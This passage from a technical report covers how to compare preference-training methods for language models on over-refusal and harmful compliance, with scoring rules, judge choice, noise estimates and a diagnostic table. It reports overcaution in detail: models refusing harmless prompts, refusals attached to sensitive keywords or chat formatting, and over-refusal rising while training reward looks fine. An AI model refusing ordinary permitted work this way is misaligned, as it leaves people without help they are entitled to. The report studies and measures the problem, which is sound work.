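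Evaluations that judge responses by meaning need a rule for partial help. The GPT-4o judge in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) counts a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal, while *DOG-DPO* (2026) counts a partial refusal as half. FalseReject sorts responses into full help, safe partial help and direct refusal. Directly refusing one of its harmless prompts always counts against the model, but safe partial help may or may not.

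The next table applies three scoring rules to the results of Aravindan and colleagues. They added a vector to models' internal states to change how often the models refuse. The plain refusal vector pushes toward refusal, and OPIUM is their adjusted version of it. The figures are failure rates in percent.

| Model | Only refusals fail | Partial help counts half | Anything short of full help fails |
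|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 24.2 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal vector | 11.6 | 36.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OPIUM | 5.7 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4 | 49.8 | 56.3 |

Unmodified Qwen does better than OPIUM if only refusals count as failures, and worse under the other two rules. The gap between Qwen and Llama is 39 points under the first rule and 13 under the last.

As with the training pairs, plainly harmless questions should get full help, while safe partial help may be the best response to dual-use questions. A comparison should therefore report all three shares and set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

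### Harmful compliance and ordinary quality

HarmBench is a common test of harmful compliance, but papers use different numbers of its prompts. Aravindan and colleagues used 320 direct requests, *Beyond Creed* (2026) also uses 320, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 602. Some of the prompts in *Beyond Creed* ask for copyrighted text. Google's small Gemma 3 4B sometimes replied to those by asking for the missing passage, and the paper counted some of these replies as refusals, which makes the model look safer than it is.

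The choice of judge matters more here than in tests of over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B label the same responses from 21 open-weight models. The two judges largely agreed on refusals of harmless prompts but differed substantially on which responses were harmful. *Safety for Whom?* uses one classifier to find unsafe content and another to find refusals, which helps distinguish safe answers from refusals. A comparison of training methods should use at least two judges and check whether they rank the methods in the same order.

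Neither rate predicts the other well enough to replace it. The table shows results from Al Hasan and Biswas on OR-Bench, in percent.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts with an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |

Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation close to zero between the two rates across their 21 models. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. The two studies tested different sets of models and measured responses to toxic prompts differently. Cui and colleagues counted rejections, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas also counted safe answers. Both results compare finished models from different developers, so neither predicts what happens when a developer changes the group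 weights in one model.

Quality on ordinary prompts needs its own test. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* reports that Qwen2.5-7B with SCD, a method that changes how the model picks each word, answered 80 percent of the OR-Bench prompts and scored 94 percent on safety. But it scored only 57 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while every other method scored between 70 and 72. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU can miss a drop in the quality of written answers. A blind comparison of responses to several hundred held-out ordinary prompts would catch more of these drops.

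Training on ordinary pairs can make a model refuse fewer harmful prompts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ran DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Afterwards, one version of its model refused 9.1 percentage points fewer harmful prompts, averaged over three tests, and another refused 6.8 points fewer. A developer should therefore measure harmful compliance even when a change to training targets only the ordinary group.

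### Setting up a fair comparison

Every method should start from the same reference policy and train on the same pairs. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 1,000 carefully filtered pairs reduced the success rate of one kind of jailbreak to 24.0 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for 5,000 unfiltered pairs. These were single runs on a small model, but they suggest that better pairs could easily matter more than better weighting. The methods should also use the same system prompt and text-generation settings, since these can change refusal rates by themselves.

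Five methods are worth running:

| Method | Settings to vary |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | β and the stopping point |
| Balanced sampling | β and the stopping point |
| Tuned fixed weights | The weights on the harmful and benign-sensitive groups |
| Safety constraint | The limit on harm, or its fixed multiplier |
| GR-DPO | The step size for the weights and the mix with the average loss |

The constrained method could be SACPO, which uses the same preference pairs. If the developer uses Safe RLHF instead, they should train its reward and cost models on the same data as the other methods. Balanced sampling and tuned fixed weights are the most important baselines, because beating only plain DPO wouldn't show that changing the weights during training helped.

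Five methods, with five settings each and four seeds per setting, require 100 runs. DPO took roughly 1.5 hours on one GPU in the B-DPO experiments, so at that rate the runs would take 150 GPU hours. Testing the models' written responses would take more time, and the constraint method may take longer to train because SACPO trains in two stages.

The tuning budget has to be equal across methods because trying more settings also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose every setting of a method has a true refusal rate of 10 percent and the developer picks the best one using 250 validation prompts. On average, the lowest of five measured rates will be about 2.2 points below the true rate, and the lowest of 25 will be about 3.7 points below. A method with five times as many settings would therefore appear about 1.5 points better without being any better. Measuring the chosen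 models on fresh prompts removes this bias, so the tuning and final test prompts should not overlap.

### Comparing at equal harmful compliance

Any method can refuse fewer harmless prompts if it's allowed to answer more harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* reports that its own method and a competitor called SCANS both answered 87 percent of the OR-Bench prompts, but scored 77 and 65 percent on safety, respectively, so the new method is clearly better than SCANS. DCR, another competitor, answered 83 percent and scored 81 percent on safety. Compared with the new method, it was four points less helpful but four points safer, so these two measures alone don't show which of the two is better.

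One way to compare models is to average two failure rates, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless prompts refused, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues do. In their tests, a method called RB let only 5.5 percent of attacks succeed but refused 76 percent of harmless prompts, for an average of 40.7 percent. A model that failed 40.7 percent of the time on both measures would get the same score, though few developers would consider the two models interchangeable.

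It's better to run each method at several settings, plot both rates and compare the methods at equal harmful compliance. These figures are invented percentages.

| Setting | Method A, harmful compliance | Method A, harmless prompts refused | Method B, harmful compliance | Method B, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 24 | 3 | 22 |
| Medium | 4 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Lenient | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

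If A were tested only at its lenient setting and B only at its strict one, A's refusal rate on harmless prompts would be 13 points lower than B's. At 5 percent harmful compliance, the methods are almost equal, with estimated refusal rates of 14.3 percent for A and 14.7 percent for B. These estimates come from linear interpolation between each method's closest settings below and above 5 percent.

The straight line is valid because a developer could achieve any interpolated rate on it by sending each prompt at random to one of the two models, though few would do this in practice.

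Measurement error in harmful compliance also affects the comparison. With 320 harmful prompts, a measured rate of 5 percent is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way. Between A's medium and lenient settings, each extra point of harmful compliance lowers the refusal rate by 1.75 points, so this uncertainty alone could shift A's result by about 4 points. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the shift would be about 2.4 points. A developer who wants to detect a small difference in over-refusal may need more harmful prompts as well as more harmless ones.

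### How much of a difference is noise

If a model refuses a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The true rate lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate 95 percent of the time.

| Test | Prompts | Measured rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless questions | 250 | 10% | ±3.7 |
| A set of 1,000 harmless prompts | 1,000 | 20% | ±2.5 |
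| FalseReject, sample of 318 | 318 | 20% | ±4.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 50% | ±2.7 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | 320 | 5% | ±2.4 |

The formula does not work when there are no failures. A model that complies with none of 320 harmful prompts may still have a true compliance rate of up to about 0.9 percent (3 divided by 320).

Related prompts give less information than independent ones. OR-Bench starts with up to five rewrites of each toxic request, and a model that refuses one may well refuse the others. If the correlation between rewrites of the same request were 0.3 and all five were in the test, 1,000 prompts would give about as much information as 450 independent ones.

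Comparing two methods on the same prompts can reduce the noise considerably. Suppose method A refuses 200 of 1,000 harmless prompts and method B refuses 170. If each method had answered different prompts, the difference of 3 points would have a margin of ±3.4, and it could easily be chance. But suppose they answered the same prompts, and 50 were refused only by A and 20 only by B. The margin is then

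1.96 × √(50 + 20 − 30²/1,000)/1,000 = 0.016

or ±1.6 points, so the difference is very unlikely to come from the choice of prompts.

Different random seeds add noise that more prompts can't remove. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, two versions of a model saw different data at the end of pretraining and then went through DPO with a low learning rate. Over three seeds, they refused 50.4 ± 1.3 and 51.4 ± 1.6 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts. If the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, the 1-point difference has a standard error of 1.2 points and could be noise. *Beyond Creed* found smaller differences between seeds on HarmBench, of 0.6 and 1.2 points.

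If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, it takes about four seeds per method to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, and about 35 to detect a difference of 1 point. A developer can realistically run four, so it makes sense to decide in advance that a gain of less than 3 points doesn't count.

### The worst of several noisy scores

A comparison of worst-group methods will naturally report the worst category as well as the average. But measured refusal rates, like the losses of small groups, are noisy, and the highest of several noisy figures is usually too high.

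The FalseReject test set has 25 prompts for each of its 44 categories if they are evenly divided. If a model's true refusal rate is exactly 20 percent in every category, the measured rate in each will typically be off by about 8 points, and the highest measured rate among the 44 will be about 39 percent on average. The model would then seem to do much worse in one category than in the others, even though it doesn't. A second model with the same average refusal rate and a different worst category might look much better or worse by chance.

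Some differences between topics are real. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people on ToxiGen, a large set of prompts about social groups, compared with 8.6 percent of harmless prompts overall. To tell such a gap from noise, a developer can find the worst category on one half of the test and measure it on the other half. Splitting FalseReject this way would leave only 12 or 13 prompts per category in each half, which is too few, so the developer would have to merge categories or collect more prompts for the suspicious ones.

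The same bias affects the three main groups, but much less. If three scores have the same true value and standard error, the highest is on average 0.85 standard errors above that value.

### Winning on loss and losing on refusals

GR-DPO trains on worst-group loss, so comparing methods on that loss favours it. The results below are invented and assume that both models comply with 4 percent of harmful prompts.

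| Measure | Tuned fixed weights | GR-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful loss | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Benign-sensitive loss | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Benign-sensitive prompts refused | 12% | 19% |

GR-DPO clearly has the lowest worst-group loss because it improved the ordinary group, where the loss was highest. It did this by shifting weight away from the benign-sensitive group, and the model now refuses more harmless questions. The ordinary group's loss may have been high only because people disagree about which answer is better.

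In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed a rise in over-refusal that a developer watching only the training reward would have missed, though they used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. During safety training of a reasoning model, the reward rose quickly in the first 40 steps. From step 40 to step 100 it stayed close to its maximum while over-refusal kept rising, which they attribute to the model relying more on sensitive words. After that, the training signal was too weak to correct the behaviour.

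### Symptoms and likely causes

The pattern of failures in a disappointing run often narrows down the cause. Some of these links between patterns and causes come from experiments on imitation training or reinforcement learning, so they can suggest where to look first but can't confirm the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss falls but refusals of harmless prompts don't | The ordinary group had the highest loss, or the refusal is still more probable than the answer | Loss and refusal rate for each group |
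| Harmful compliance rises while the harmful group's loss falls | Pairs of similar responses are making the preferred refusals less likely | Log-probability of the preferred responses |
| Refusals cluster around one word | Training attached a stock apology to prompts with that word, as Kim and Kim found | Refusal rate for each keyword |
| Safety drops when the chat format changes | The model learned to refuse in response to the formatting, as in *DeShortcut-Align* | Harmful prompts with and without the usual template |
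| XSTest improves but OR-Bench and FalseReject don't | XSTest was already too easy, or the training data resemble it | Prompts from sources not used in training |
| Refusals fall but users still get little help | Refusals turned into partial answers | Shares of full and partial help |
| Safety drops after adding ordinary pairs | General preferences weakened refusals | Harmful compliance before and after adding them |
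| One group takes nearly all the weight | A small group with a large correction factor, or mislabelled prompts | The step size, and the group's highest-loss pairs |
| The ranking changes with the judge | The judges disagree about what counts as harmful | A sample of disputed responses, read by people |
| The ranking changes with the seed | The difference is smaller than the noise | More seeds, and the same prompts for every method |
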